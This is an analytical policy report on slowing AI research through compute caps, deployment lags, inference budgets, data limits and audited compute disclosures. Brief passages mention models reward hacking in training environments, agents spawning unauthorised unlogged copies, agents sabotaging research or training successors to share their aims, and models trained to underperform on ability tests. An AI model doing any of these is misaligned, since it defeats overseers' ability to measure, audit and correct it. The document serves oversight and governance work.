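The study is also better evidence that experiment size doesn't limit progress than that total compute doesn't, because it leaves out failed experiments. Suppose that only one idea in twenty works and that each test takes 10^21 operations. The published paper reports only the 10^21 operations for the successful test, but the company uses an average of 2 × 10^22 for each success. A cap of 10^21 operations per experiment would allow all of these tests, while a cap of 10^21 operations per month in total would allow one test a month, or one success every twenty months on average. The study also excludes the private discoveries of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning research could have quite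 different compute needs.

### From small models to large ones

A size cap does little to slow progress if researchers can learn what they need from small models. Thirteen of the improvements on Barnett's list are faster ways to do mathematically the same calculation. They don't change a model's answers, whether the model is small or large, although engineers still need many chips to check the gain in speed.

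Other changes alter what the model learns, and their benefits may shrink or grow with size. Researchers often deal with this by training small models of increasing size, fitting a curve to the results and extending it to larger models. For Llama 3, Meta used about 6.6 × 10^22 operations on these experiments, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold, and well over 10^25 on the largest model. Meta could therefore use much smaller runs to plan a very large one, at least for deciding how to divide compute between model size and data.

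Companies don't always trust small tests, though. Before using "fill-in-middle" training, in which a model learns to supply missing text, in its own models, DeepSeek repeated experiments on the method. These repeat experiments took 8.6 × 10^22 operations, about a third more than the original research. Barnett warns that follow-up tests at large scale can take much more compute than the first experiments, and that only some of the papers include any. Nobody has published a count of how many ideas succeed at small scale but fail at large scale, which is the number a regulator would most need to choose a size cap.

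### What OpenAI has published about its experiments

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level in August 2026 since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI gives no absolute number. It links the increase to its coding agents but also says that its compute grew considerably over the period. The measure doesn't account for the size of the experiments, so it could have risen because researchers had more chips or because they broke their work into smaller tests.

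The same report gives a rare example of how a company responds to restrictions on part of its training. On August 7, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to higher-security systems after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the number assigned to other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. By these figures, total compute in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by only about 2%.

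The restriction was a security measure and the comparison covers only one week, so the comparison can't show how much research slowed. Work on other models may have been much less useful to OpenAI. But the comparison does show how quickly a company can find another use for its chips. If a rule restricts one kind of training run without limiting total research compute, regulators can expect a similar shift.

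### The software overhang

When a rule delays large training runs but experiments continue, developers find better algorithms faster than they can use them in new models. Lifland calls this unused progress a "software overhang" and sees two dangers in it. AI ability could jump when large runs resume, and the algorithms could reach China or other developers, through theft or otherwise, while the developers who found them wait to use them.

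Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. Suppose a rule stops large runs for 18 months while software keeps improving at that rate and companies add enough chips for the largest possible run to grow fourfold a year. By the end of the delay, software is about 5 times as efficient and the largest possible run is 8 times as large, so the first new model could use the equivalent of about 42 times as much training compute as the last one. Without the delay, companies would have released other models along the way, and people would have had time to study each one.

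| During an 18-month delay | Software efficiency | Largest possible run | Combined jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues at full speed | 5.2 times | 8 times | 42 times |
| Research runs at half speed | 2.3 times | 8 times | 18 times |
| Research runs at half speed and companies add no chips | 2.3 times | No change | 2.3 times |

The second row supports Lifland's view that a limit on software research makes a delay more effective. But even in the first row, chips account for over half the jump on a logarithmic scale, and slower research doesn't reduce their contribution. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* argues that holding back software efficiency can even make later progress faster. If hardware and investment keep growing, companies will have enough compute to run more AI researchers when automation takes off, and those researchers will have more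 easy improvements left to find. This result depends on AI becoming able to do the research fairly soon and on hardware growing throughout the delay.

The example probably overstates how much software progress companies can store. Without large runs, researchers can't be sure which methods work at full scale, so some improvements would fail when tried in a large run. This would make the jump smaller on average. The jump would also be harder to predict, because the first large run would combine many changes that nobody had tested together.

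### The case for delaying large runs anyway

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines an overhang by how quickly leading companies could increase AI ability if they wanted to and had permission, especially by scaling up training. It argues that a limit on training compute leads to rapid progress later only if companies can largely catch up once the limit suddenly ends or they evade it. A regulator could avoid a sudden end by raising the permitted run size in steps, for example by doubling it every three months. Releasing the whole 42-fold increase in the first row of the table would then take more than five doublings, or about 16 months. This helps only if the regulator can keep the limit in place until the last step.

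Delays also become more useful once agents do much of the research. Agents can improve the tools around a model immediately, but many better training methods make the agents more capable only after someone trains a new model. Until then, the existing agents must keep doing the research, so the overhang grows more slowly than it would if better agents kept replacing them.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* estimates how much retraining would slow a software intelligence explosion. Its simulation starts with algorithms that double in efficiency every month, about ten times today's rate. Retraining makes the explosion last about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30 days. With a 100-day first run, the explosion takes more than ten months in all but the most extreme cases. The simulation includes no regulator,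 so the slowdown comes only from training time. A mandatory wait before each run would make retraining take longer, although companies might respond with fewer, larger upgrades or more improvements that need no retraining.

Large runs are also easier to detect than experiments, since they need many connected chips for weeks or months. Delaying them can directly prevent a dangerous model from being trained, whatever happens to research. If the main danger comes from models above a certain size, a year's delay gives safety researchers a year to work with less capable ones. The delay is less useful if theft is likely, because the research ideas accumulated during it may then help a developer that isn't under the limit.

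## Inference budgets and model limits for AI research agents

A company banned from large training runs could still use its existing models for research. Each copy of a research agent uses part of the company's inference capacity, so a limit on that capacity would restrict research labor, much as the shortage of skilled people once did. A regulator could instead restrict how capable the agents are, for example by allowing only older models to do research.

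### From chips to a research workforce

The number of agents a company can run at once is:

agents = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per agent

A chip produces the most text in total when it handles many requests together, but each request then takes longer. A company can therefore use the same chips to run many slow agents or fewer fast ones. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks efficiency and TCO* describes separate measures for tokens per second per chip and per user.

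The figures behind Chan, Winter and colleagues' estimate of OpenAI's potential workforce supply values for an example. They imply about 17.4 tokens a second for each agent and a total capacity of about 116 million tokens a second. Suppose the company gives a tenth of that capacity to research agents, and each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second, a round number chosen for the example. The research share then takes about 11,600 chips:

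11,600 × 1,000 ÷ 17.4 ≈ 667,000 agents

These agents work around the clock, so each day they do about 2 million eight-hour workdays of work. The total grows if tokens become cheaper or a better model gets more done per token.

| Change, with the same chips | Tokens per second | Agents at once | Work per day, in today's workdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 million | 667,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per token halves | 23.1 million | 1.3 million | 4 million |
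| New model does twice as much per token | 11.6 million | 667,000 | 4 million |
| Both | 23.1 million | 1.3 million | 8 million |

A limit on tokens would prevent the growth in the second row but not in the third. A limit on chip-hours would not prevent either.

Such conversions are very rough. In one Anthropic safety project, agents used about $22.50 of compute per hour of work. At that price, a tenth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to compute for 2026 would pay for only about 25,000 agents working around the clock. The two calculations use data from different companies, and the Anthropic figure may include experiments as well as the agents. But a regulator who set a dollar budget and expected a workforce of 25,000 could be wrong by a factor of more than 20.

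*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) applies the same conversion to countries. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and Parrack argues that this will become an advantage in speed and manpower as AI improves.

### Choosing a unit for the budget

Token counts may be a poor measure of an agent's inference budget, because agents read far more than they write. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that agents now account for most of the traffic on commercial inference systems. Its benchmark of coding agents uses contexts of a million tokens, and more than 95% of what an agent reads comes from a cache of calculations for text the model has already processed.

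An agent that rereads a million tokens of code and notes at each of 100 steps reads 100 million tokens in total. If 95% of those come from the cache, the chips process only 5 million afresh. The agent might write 500,000 tokens. The largest of these counts is 200 times the smallest, so whoever sets a token budget has to specify which one it limits.

| Unit | What it counts well | What it misses |
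|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The volume of text from one model | How much a better model does with each token |
| Chip-hours | Use of a physical resource | Better software and chips that suit agents |
| Dollars | Services bought from another company | Falling prices, and internal use that has no market price |
| Agent-hours | The closest equivalent of staff time | The speed and ability of each agent |

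Comparing chip-hours across chip types requires a conversion, and the usual one fits agents poorly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold, while compute measured by 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. A company whose chips changed in the same way could run about 77% more agents after a year with the same number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI now uses a separate index for inference that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, as Li (2026) explains in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Any such index needs frequent revision. *About InferenceX*, from SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind the AgentX benchmark, warns that fixed benchmarks quickly become obsolete because software and models change so fast.

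A fixed dollar budget buys more inference as prices fall, but how much more depends on the task. *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025) shows this for the prices that customers pay. A company running its own agents would also have to choose an internal price, and a low one would let the same budget cover more inference.

A company can get around a limit on agent-hours more simply, by running each agent twice as fast to halve its recorded hours, or by counting an agent and the twenty helpers it starts as one worker. Chip-hours are the best of the four measures to limit because an auditor can compare the total with the chips the company has. The limit would still need to fall over time to keep the AI workforce from growing.

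### Separating research from other internal use

In the logs that Dean and Larsen propose, each entry for a company's internal inference lists the requesting account, chip type, time, model and number of tokens, and usually includes a transcript. It also records whether the output feeds into training, and it links to any research jobs the agent started. The entries for those jobs link back to the agent, so an auditor can trace work from an agent to an experiment and on to further agents.

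It is hard to classify a company's internal inference by purpose. Suppose a model spends an hour making a slow program run faster. The company could be testing the model, improving a product, collecting examples for the next round of training, speeding up its own experiments, or doing several of these at once. The model, chips and transcript could look the same in every case. Dean and Larsen count all of this work as internal inference, then divide it according to whether it advances capabilities.

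The purpose of work can also change after it is finished. If a company tests a model in March and trains another model on the transcripts in June, somebody would have to correct the March entry. Product work is also hard to separate from research. A cheaper way to serve customers usually makes research agents cheaper too, and a company's researchers may use the same coding product it is improving for customers. The links between agents and jobs show when an agent starts an experiment, but not when one reads the results and tells a researcher what to try next.

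A regulator could count all internal agent use as research unless the company shows otherwise. The company would then have to label the exceptions, and an auditor would have to read a sample of transcripts. This would give the company less reason to be vague. Some bookkeeping and customer support would also count against the research budget, though a regulator could set the budget slightly higher to allow for them.

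### Deployment lags and freezes

A rule about which models may do research needs fewer of these judgments, especially if it covers all the work a company's staff do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as the deployment of AI systems within the companies that develop them. They expect the most advanced future systems to be deployed this way first. A deployment lag delays this internal use.

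The AI Futures Project suggested in August 2026 that companies do AI R&D only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company could start using a model finished on January 1 for research on October 1. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, also allow for a version based on ability that would let a company use new models if they are no more capable than the ones it trained nine months earlier.

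The two versions would affect the size of the workforce differently. Under the version based on ability, a company could train a new model that matches the old one but costs a third as much to run, and replace each old agent with three new ones. Under the version based on dates, the company would have to wait nine months to use the cheaper model. In both versions, the company could still improve the tools around an old model, run more copies of it and give each copy more time to work.

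A freeze sets a level of ability above which no model may do AI R&D. The agents then stop improving until someone raises the level, although the company can still add copies and make them cheaper to run. A freeze requires a trustworthy test of ability, whereas a lag based on dates requires only a record of when training ended.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (Anna Wang, 2026) proposes a much shorter wait for a different purpose, safety testing. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact internal numbers. For a fixed number of days after that, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, since some problems appear only when models work for a long time or in large groups.

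Wang's rule would cover a family of models once any version was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Wang chose to let training continue during the wait because blocking it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing and build up unused algorithms. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version for a specific task, such as countering a model that was already causing damage.

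A ten-day lag would hardly slow research, but a nine-month lag could slow it considerably if agents were improving quickly. If agents supply all research labor and compute is fixed, the effect of a nine-month lag under the labor^0.55 × compute^0.45 formula depends on how fast better models increase labor.

| Labor from agents doubles every | Labor under the lag | Progress compared with no lag |
|---|---|---|
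| 12 months | 59% | 75% |
| 6 months | 35% | 56% |
| 3 months | 13% | 32% |

The table compares the lagged company with one that uses its newest models on the same day. This comparison overstates the lag's lasting effect, because slower progress also narrows the gap between new models and nine-month-old ones. The effect is also smaller while people still do part of the research.

The lag also limits the speed of the feedback loop. If one model helps build a better one, the better model can't contribute to research for at least nine months. Three such steps in a row take more than two years, however quickly each model is trained. A limit on compute doesn't impose a minimum time like this.

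### Lags compared with compute caps

Lifland and Dean wrote their comparison in response to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who argues for blocking internal deployment rather than moving compute away from research. Hubinger mostly has in mind a system of risk assessments, in which a company would have to show that a model was safe enough before using it, so the length of the delay would depend on the evidence. AI Futures Project has described a similar system with outside assessors and a maximum permitted level of risk. It considers this the best option if done well, but says it would be slow to prepare and, because judgments of risk are subjective, vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

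Lifland and Dean judge that, as separate rules, caps on research compute are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, but they say they may well change their minds. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two to get the immediate slowdown of a cap and the long-term benefits of a lag or freeze. Otherwise, if one were much easier to adopt, they would support that one. The August proposal, which they helped write, had recommended choosing between compute allocations and a limit on the ability of research agents.

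Under the same formula, with agents doing all the work, the earlier example of a cap at 15% of a company's compute cuts progress to about 23% of its former rate. A nine-month lag cuts it to 75% when labor doubles every year, and approaches the cap's effect only when labor doubles every few months. A lag is therefore weak at first and automatically becomes stronger as research accelerates.

A lag gives a company less incentive to rush new models than a compute cap does. Under a cap, research chips are scarce, so the company has a strong incentive to run its most capable agents on them as soon as it can. Under a lag, finishing a model a month early brings no research advantage until nine months later, though the company could still rush to sell it. One advantage of a cap is that the company can earn money by using the displaced chips to serve customers. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch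 coming?*, finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

The safety arguments for limiting agents' ability also differ from those for limiting their number. AI Futures Project points out that a limit on ability delays when agents could sabotage research or train the next model to share their aims. Reducing the number of agents doesn't remove that danger, because a single capable agent with access to the training code might be enough. A nine-month lag also gives people time to find a model's flaws before it helps to build its successor.

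But a lag doesn't directly restrict the models a company trains. A company could still use all its compute, along with people and older agents, to build a dangerous model, then sell it or have it stolen. A cap slows that model's development too. The lag may also hold back safety researchers, who would often benefit from the best available agents. Exempting their work would bring back the problem of deciding what each agent was doing.

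### Research done through outside AI services

Lifland and Dean distinguish internal-only lags, which delay a company's own use of its new models, from uniform lags, which also delay customers' use. Two rival companies with similar models could comply with an internal-only lag and lose almost nothing by renting each other's newest model for research.

Jeremy Howard, a machine learning researcher whose comments Willison (2026) published, suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should not use it to work on frontier AI, while everyone else should have access to it. The frontier could still advance under this proposal, because the second-ranked company could use the top model to build a better one, though Howard wrote that "by definition" it would not. The proposal would spread power more evenly, which Howard also wanted, but Howard does not favor slowing AI's self-improvement.

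If a company delays only the public release of a model, it can keep using the model for research while rivals and outside testers have no access to it. *Beware delaying public deployment* therefore argues against such delays unless the company also delays development and internal use. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* discusses requiring companies to open internal models to outsiders. A company could undermine that rule by serving outsiders a weakened version or charging competitors extremely high prices, so someone would have to compare the internal and external versions and regulate the price.

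A uniform lag on AI research would stop rivals from trading access, but only if sellers could recognize the research. Sellers would need to know who their customers were, including those who bought through a reseller, and to distinguish frontier research from ordinary machine learning at a bank or university. Some customers have agreements that prevent the seller from storing their text. Dean and Larsen's logs have no transcripts for these customers, so an auditor could see how many tokens they used but not what work they did. A seller could refuse such agreements to other AI companies, though a front company might still get one.

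A regulator could also check the buyer's accounts, counting rented agents toward the buyer's inference budget and comparing its payments with sellers' records. This would catch large purchases more easily than small ones. At $22.50 an hour, a thousand agents working around the clock for a month would cost about $16 million, or roughly half of 1% of what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in a month. Employees could also use personal accounts, so the rule would have to cover those accounts, and the company would need to control which services its computers could reach.

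Finished results are harder to track than rented agents. Lifland warns that a company's externally deployed models could do AI research that somebody then brings back into the company. A contractor might run the newest model for a month and hand over a better training method in a few lines of code. The rule could treat affiliates and contractors as part of the company, and require the company to record the source of each major change to its training methods. Auditors would need access to the code, its history and the people who wrote it. Even then, nobody could reasonably forbid a company to use ideas from published papers, including those based on research done with the newest models.

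The remaining risk is that agents run unlogged. Staff might run an agent on machines outside the logging system, or an agent might start copies of itself without permission. The company could reduce this risk by allowing models to run only on machines that log automatically, and by storing the models' weights where no other machine can copy them. Neither step would catch agents on undeclared chips, so Lifland thinks a lag, like a compute cap, requires an inventory of all the company's compute.

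### How the limits perform on the four tests

| | Inference budget in chip-hours | Lag based on dates | Freeze at a set ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring | Easy to count, but the purpose of each use is open to dispute | Easy to record when training ended | Needs a reliable test of research ability |
| Checking from outside | Needs complete logs and a sample of transcripts | Needs proof of which model each agent uses | Needs the same proof, plus access for testing |
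| Evading | Relabel research as evaluation or product work, or rent agents | Rent newer models, or run more copies of old ones | Rent stronger models, or train a model to score badly |
| Leverage | High only if research labor is scarce | Grows as progress accelerates | Grows as the best models pull further ahead of the permitted level |

The main weakness of all three today is that they are hard for outsiders to check. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), which is about international agreements, states that the technical tools for verification aren't ready to deploy. In the meantime, a domestic regulator could send auditors into companies. The simplest rule to audit would be a date-based lag on all internal use, because auditors would have to confirm which model is running but would ask about the work only when the company relies on an exception such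 as safety testing.

The effect of an inference budget is the least certain entry in the table, because it depends on whether experiments are the bottleneck. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, the rapid improvement of AI by AI would be about 6 times slower, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. But that estimate is for cutting compute for agents, experiments and final training runs in the same proportion, so it doesn't show the effect of limiting agents alone.

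A company under such a limit would also move the spare chips to experiments. Suppose it has 100 units of research compute, with 55 for agents and 45 for experiments, and a rule limits agents to 10. By the same formula as before, progress would fall to 39% of its former rate if the 45 units taken from agents sat idle, but only to 53% if the company used them for experiments.

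## Data and training environments

A company that can't get more chips or agents can still improve its models by training them on better data. But data would be a poor input to limit, because companies can copy it easily and nobody has a good unit for measuring it. Companies also can't see what data their rivals train on, though they can roughly estimate how many chips their rivals have. Records of data are more useful for checking whether companies comply with other limits.

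### Four kinds of training data

Pretraining mostly uses public text, such as web pages, books and code. Later training uses more specialized material. Experts write sample answers or grade a model's attempts, and customers' conversations show what people want from the model and where it fails. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and environments in which the model can attempt them. Each task combines an instruction with a grader, usually a program that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this industry for Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of Excel in which a model has to turn raw data into a table of revenue by region. The grader then compares the table with a correct one.

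| Data | Who supplies it | Usual count | Record of a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public text | Websites, publishers and free archives | Tokens | None for a download, a contract for a license |
| Expert work | Data companies that hire doctors, lawyers and researchers | Hours or examples | Contracts and invoices |
| Customer use | The AI company's own customers | Conversations or tokens | No purchase, but the company has logs |
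| Tasks and environments | Startups, data companies, software makers and in-house teams | Tasks or environments | Contracts if bought, only code and staff time if built in-house |

An auditor with access to a company's ledger could find large purchases of training environments, since these contracts often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Summaries of company finances are less helpful. Epoch AI, for example, divides spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai into compute, staff and other costs, and doesn't list data separately.

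### Spending on experts and environments

Mercor, one of the largest data companies, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that develop AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, a summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to the experts who do the work. Scale AI, an earlier leader that Meta has since mostly absorbed, had revenue of more than $1.4 billion in 2024, according to SemiAnalysis. One supplier quoted in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat* reports 2.5 million hours of expert work in a single quarter, roughly the hours of 4,800 full-time workers.

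The market for training environments is newer. By September 2025, Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's research compute, projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, and conclude that spending on compute will still far exceed spending on environments.

Environments may have a large effect on progress even though they account for a small share of spending. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, while Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute to train on each one, so a bad task wastes that compute as well as its own price. Models often find ways to get a high score without solving the problem, for example by looking up a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Preventing this takes many rounds of checking,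 and Barber and Denain consider the supply of good tasks a key bottleneck. A limit on new tasks might slow progress considerably if companies couldn't get around it.

AI companies could get around it by building the tasks themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that they were already doing "substantially more" of this in-house, partly to keep their plans secret and partly because they have more expertise in some fields, including AI research. The tasks that would make a model a better AI researcher are therefore among the least likely to appear in purchase records.

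Buyers could also order through front companies. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, writes that Mercor serves AI developers and ordinary businesses with the same experts and methods, so such orders might not stand out. Sellers also work across borders. For example, Mercor is seeking customers among Chinese AI developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

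### The remaining human text

The supply of public text might limit AI progress even without regulation. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. It projected that, if the trends of the time continued, developers would use all of it in training sometime between 2026 and 2032. A regulator could do little to make this happen sooner, because large developers already have their own copies of much of the text.

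Developers can add to the supply of training data with synthetic data, which is text that a model generates. This works best in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and discard the wrong ones. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, averaging around 5,000 tokens each, to transfer much of the reasoning ability of its R1 model to smaller Qwen models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, compared with 79.8% for R1. The one with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 28.9%, so the size of the model being trained also matters.

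The Qwen models had already gone through ordinary pretraining, so the experiment shows that synthetic data can supplement human text but not that it can replace it. Synthetic data may also be less useful for teaching facts. OpenAI's "mini" models, which learn from larger models, often do worse on questions that require a lot of knowledge, though their smaller size may be part of the reason.

### Tokens as a unit

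DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to about 4 billion tokens, or 1/75,000 of the estimated stock of human text. They would count for little against a limit on tokens, even though they greatly improved the student models' mathematics. The same Epoch AI article reports that Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the tokens. If other developers could match that efficiency, a rule that cut their training tokens by five-sixths might not slow them at all. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on what distillation contributed.

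Rewriting data also changes the count. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), which reports on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers there selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. Translation doubles the number of examples without adding a newly solved problem. Deleting duplicate pages reduces the number of tokens but leaves the content the same. The total also depends on the program that splits text into tokens, so two companies could report different counts for identical text.

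Counting tasks or environments is no better. A copy of a spreadsheet program may support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains just one. A simple task costs $200, but a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the original form of distillation, the student learns the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. An outside company usually sees only the teacher's text, but it can still train its own model on that text to produce similar answers.

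Distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher model, takes less compute than reinforcement learning because the teacher can correct every token, while reinforcement learning often gives a single score for a whole attempt. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites a report on Qwen3, in which distillation took about a tenth of the chip-hours of reinforcement learning and gave better results.

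The formula for training compute gives 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^9), or about 7.7 × 10^20 operations, for one pass through 4 billion tokens with a student of 32 billion parameters. Eight H100s running at half their peak speed could do that in a little over two days. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10^24 operations, about 5,000 times as many. The figure for the student excludes the compute used to generate the answers and to pretrain the student, so distillation takes this little compute only for a company that already has a good model to improve.

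Such a small job can easily cross borders. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but resellers spread requests over many accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) reports a later accusation against operators linked to Alibaba, which brings the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges. These are Anthropic's own counts.

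It is unclear how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation. Three US security agencies wrote in a joint advisory that distillation campaigns "form the core" of Chinese companies' AI strategy, CyberScoop reports. China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusations and says distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, but two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations also credited better engineering, algorithms and data.

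On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by November 2025. SCSP points out that these scores don't show how much of China's progress came from distillation and how much from its own research. How companies divide their research compute gives only weak evidence on this. If distillation had replaced most research, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of that compute for final training runs. Epoch AI finds this pattern at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

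Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can make training several times as efficient but can't fully compensate for having a tenth of the compute. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that distilled data mainly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the largest gains. Anthropic, which supports export controls, argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. The R1 example suggests that distillation needs few chips, but the reinforcement learning that follows can need many.

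Distillation therefore weakens a limit on compute without making it useless. A company under a domestic limit could train on answers from a rival abroad that has none, and the rival would supply most of the compute behind those answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, but have to detect violations themselves. Open models are even harder to control because developers can download and run them without an account. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models, so ability also moves from China to the United States.

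### How a compute limit restricts data

Much of data preparation runs on chips. A model with 10 billion parameters would use about 6 × 10^24 operations to read all 300 trillion tokens of human text once and judge their quality, which is more than half the EU's compute threshold for training a model. Companies can filter with much smaller models, but these make cruder judgments. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* describes most distillation as this kind of processing, in which a developer uses a lot of compute to get a few high-quality tokens.

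Finding good examples by trial and error also takes a lot of compute. Developers want tasks that are hard but not impossible, and some accept tasks that a model solves in only 2% of its attempts. At that rate, each correct solution takes 50 attempts on average, and a developer with half the compute gets half as many solutions.

Buying more tasks doesn't remove this constraint. At the usual prices, a billion dollars buys between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. At Mechanize's figure of $2,400 of compute per task, training on them would cost between $1.2 billion and $12 billion. The buyer could use less compute on each task, but the model would then learn less from it.

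A cap on an AI company's compute would only partly restrict its data production, because other companies can do some of the work. Human experts need few chips. Data companies also run models themselves, and Mercor says it spends three times as much on inference as on salaries, according to TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation*. The cap would not cover this inference unless it also counted the compute used to produce purchased data.

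### Where data records help an auditor

Dean and Larsen propose logs of customer use that mark which conversations feed training, so that a company can't present compute that improves its models as ordinary customer service. From these logs, customers could also find out whether a company keeps its promises about their data.

A list of the sources of a model's training data would help an auditor detect distillation, especially if the auditor also had logs from the teacher model's provider. Anthropic traced some accounts to particular researchers by examining the details of their requests. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw the company redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours. If a developer instead runs an open model as the teacher on its own chips, no outside provider has logs of the requests, so an auditor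 would need the developer's internal records.

Orders for environments can also show what abilities a company plans to train. A large order for tasks in AI research or hacking would give an auditor reason to test the next model on those skills before the company uses it. The auditor could also use the number of tasks to roughly check the company's reported compute. Training on 100,000 tasks at $2,400 each would take about $240 million of compute. If the company reported only $20 million for reinforcement learning, the auditor could ask whether it had left most of the tasks unused, spent far less on each one or trained on chips it hadn't declared.

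## Dividing a company's compute between research and other uses

A company that faces a limit on training runs, research agents or data can usually move its chips to another kind of research. A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research would cover all of these activities. The most detailed version is Dean and Larsen's proposal of November 2026. AI companies would first publish verified compute allocation disclosures, which are regular reports of how they divide their compute, each checked by an outside auditor. They would then shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety work.

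### From a log entry to a published share

The process begins with a database of everything that runs on the company's chips. Each entry records the chip-hours, chip type, time, and person or account responsible. An entry's other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What the entry adds |
|---|---|
| Research jobs | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any jobs or agents that the job started |
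| Serving customers | Model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, and a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids storing one |
| Internal inference | The same as for customers, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, and the work it monitors |

The company then converts the chip-hours to a common unit. In one of Dean and Larsen's sample entries, a training job uses 96,000 hours on GB200 chips. At Epoch AI's rate of about 2.5 H100s per B200, that is 240,000 H100-hours if each logged hour is for one B200, or 480,000 if it is for a whole GB200, which contains two B200s.

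The conversion rate can also change the shares. If a company does its research on 1,000 B200s and serves customers with 2,500 H100s, research takes 50% of its compute at a rate of 2.5 H100s per B200, 44% at a rate of 2, and 67% at the rate of 5 that suits 4-bit work. Dean and Larsen therefore propose that companies publish their conversion rates. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that technical ambiguities like this one create loopholes in laws that rely on compute figures. They propose seven principles for accounting standards, which aim to reduce gaming, keep rules consistent across companies and avoid discouraging work that lowers risk.

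Next, the company sorts the entries into capabilities research and everything else. AI systems do part of the sorting and people do the rest. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

The company must also estimate its idle compute, which includes spare machines, machines that are down, and new racks not yet in use. A dishonest company could hide research by overstating this figure. If 7% of its chips are idle and it reports 17%, it can use a tenth of its compute for unreported research. Physical evidence, such as the chips' power draw, could expose the difference.

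Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results perhaps every two weeks. Each report would give the overall division of compute, the method, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimated error rate. It would also describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects the company classified as something other than capabilities research, weighted toward larger projects.

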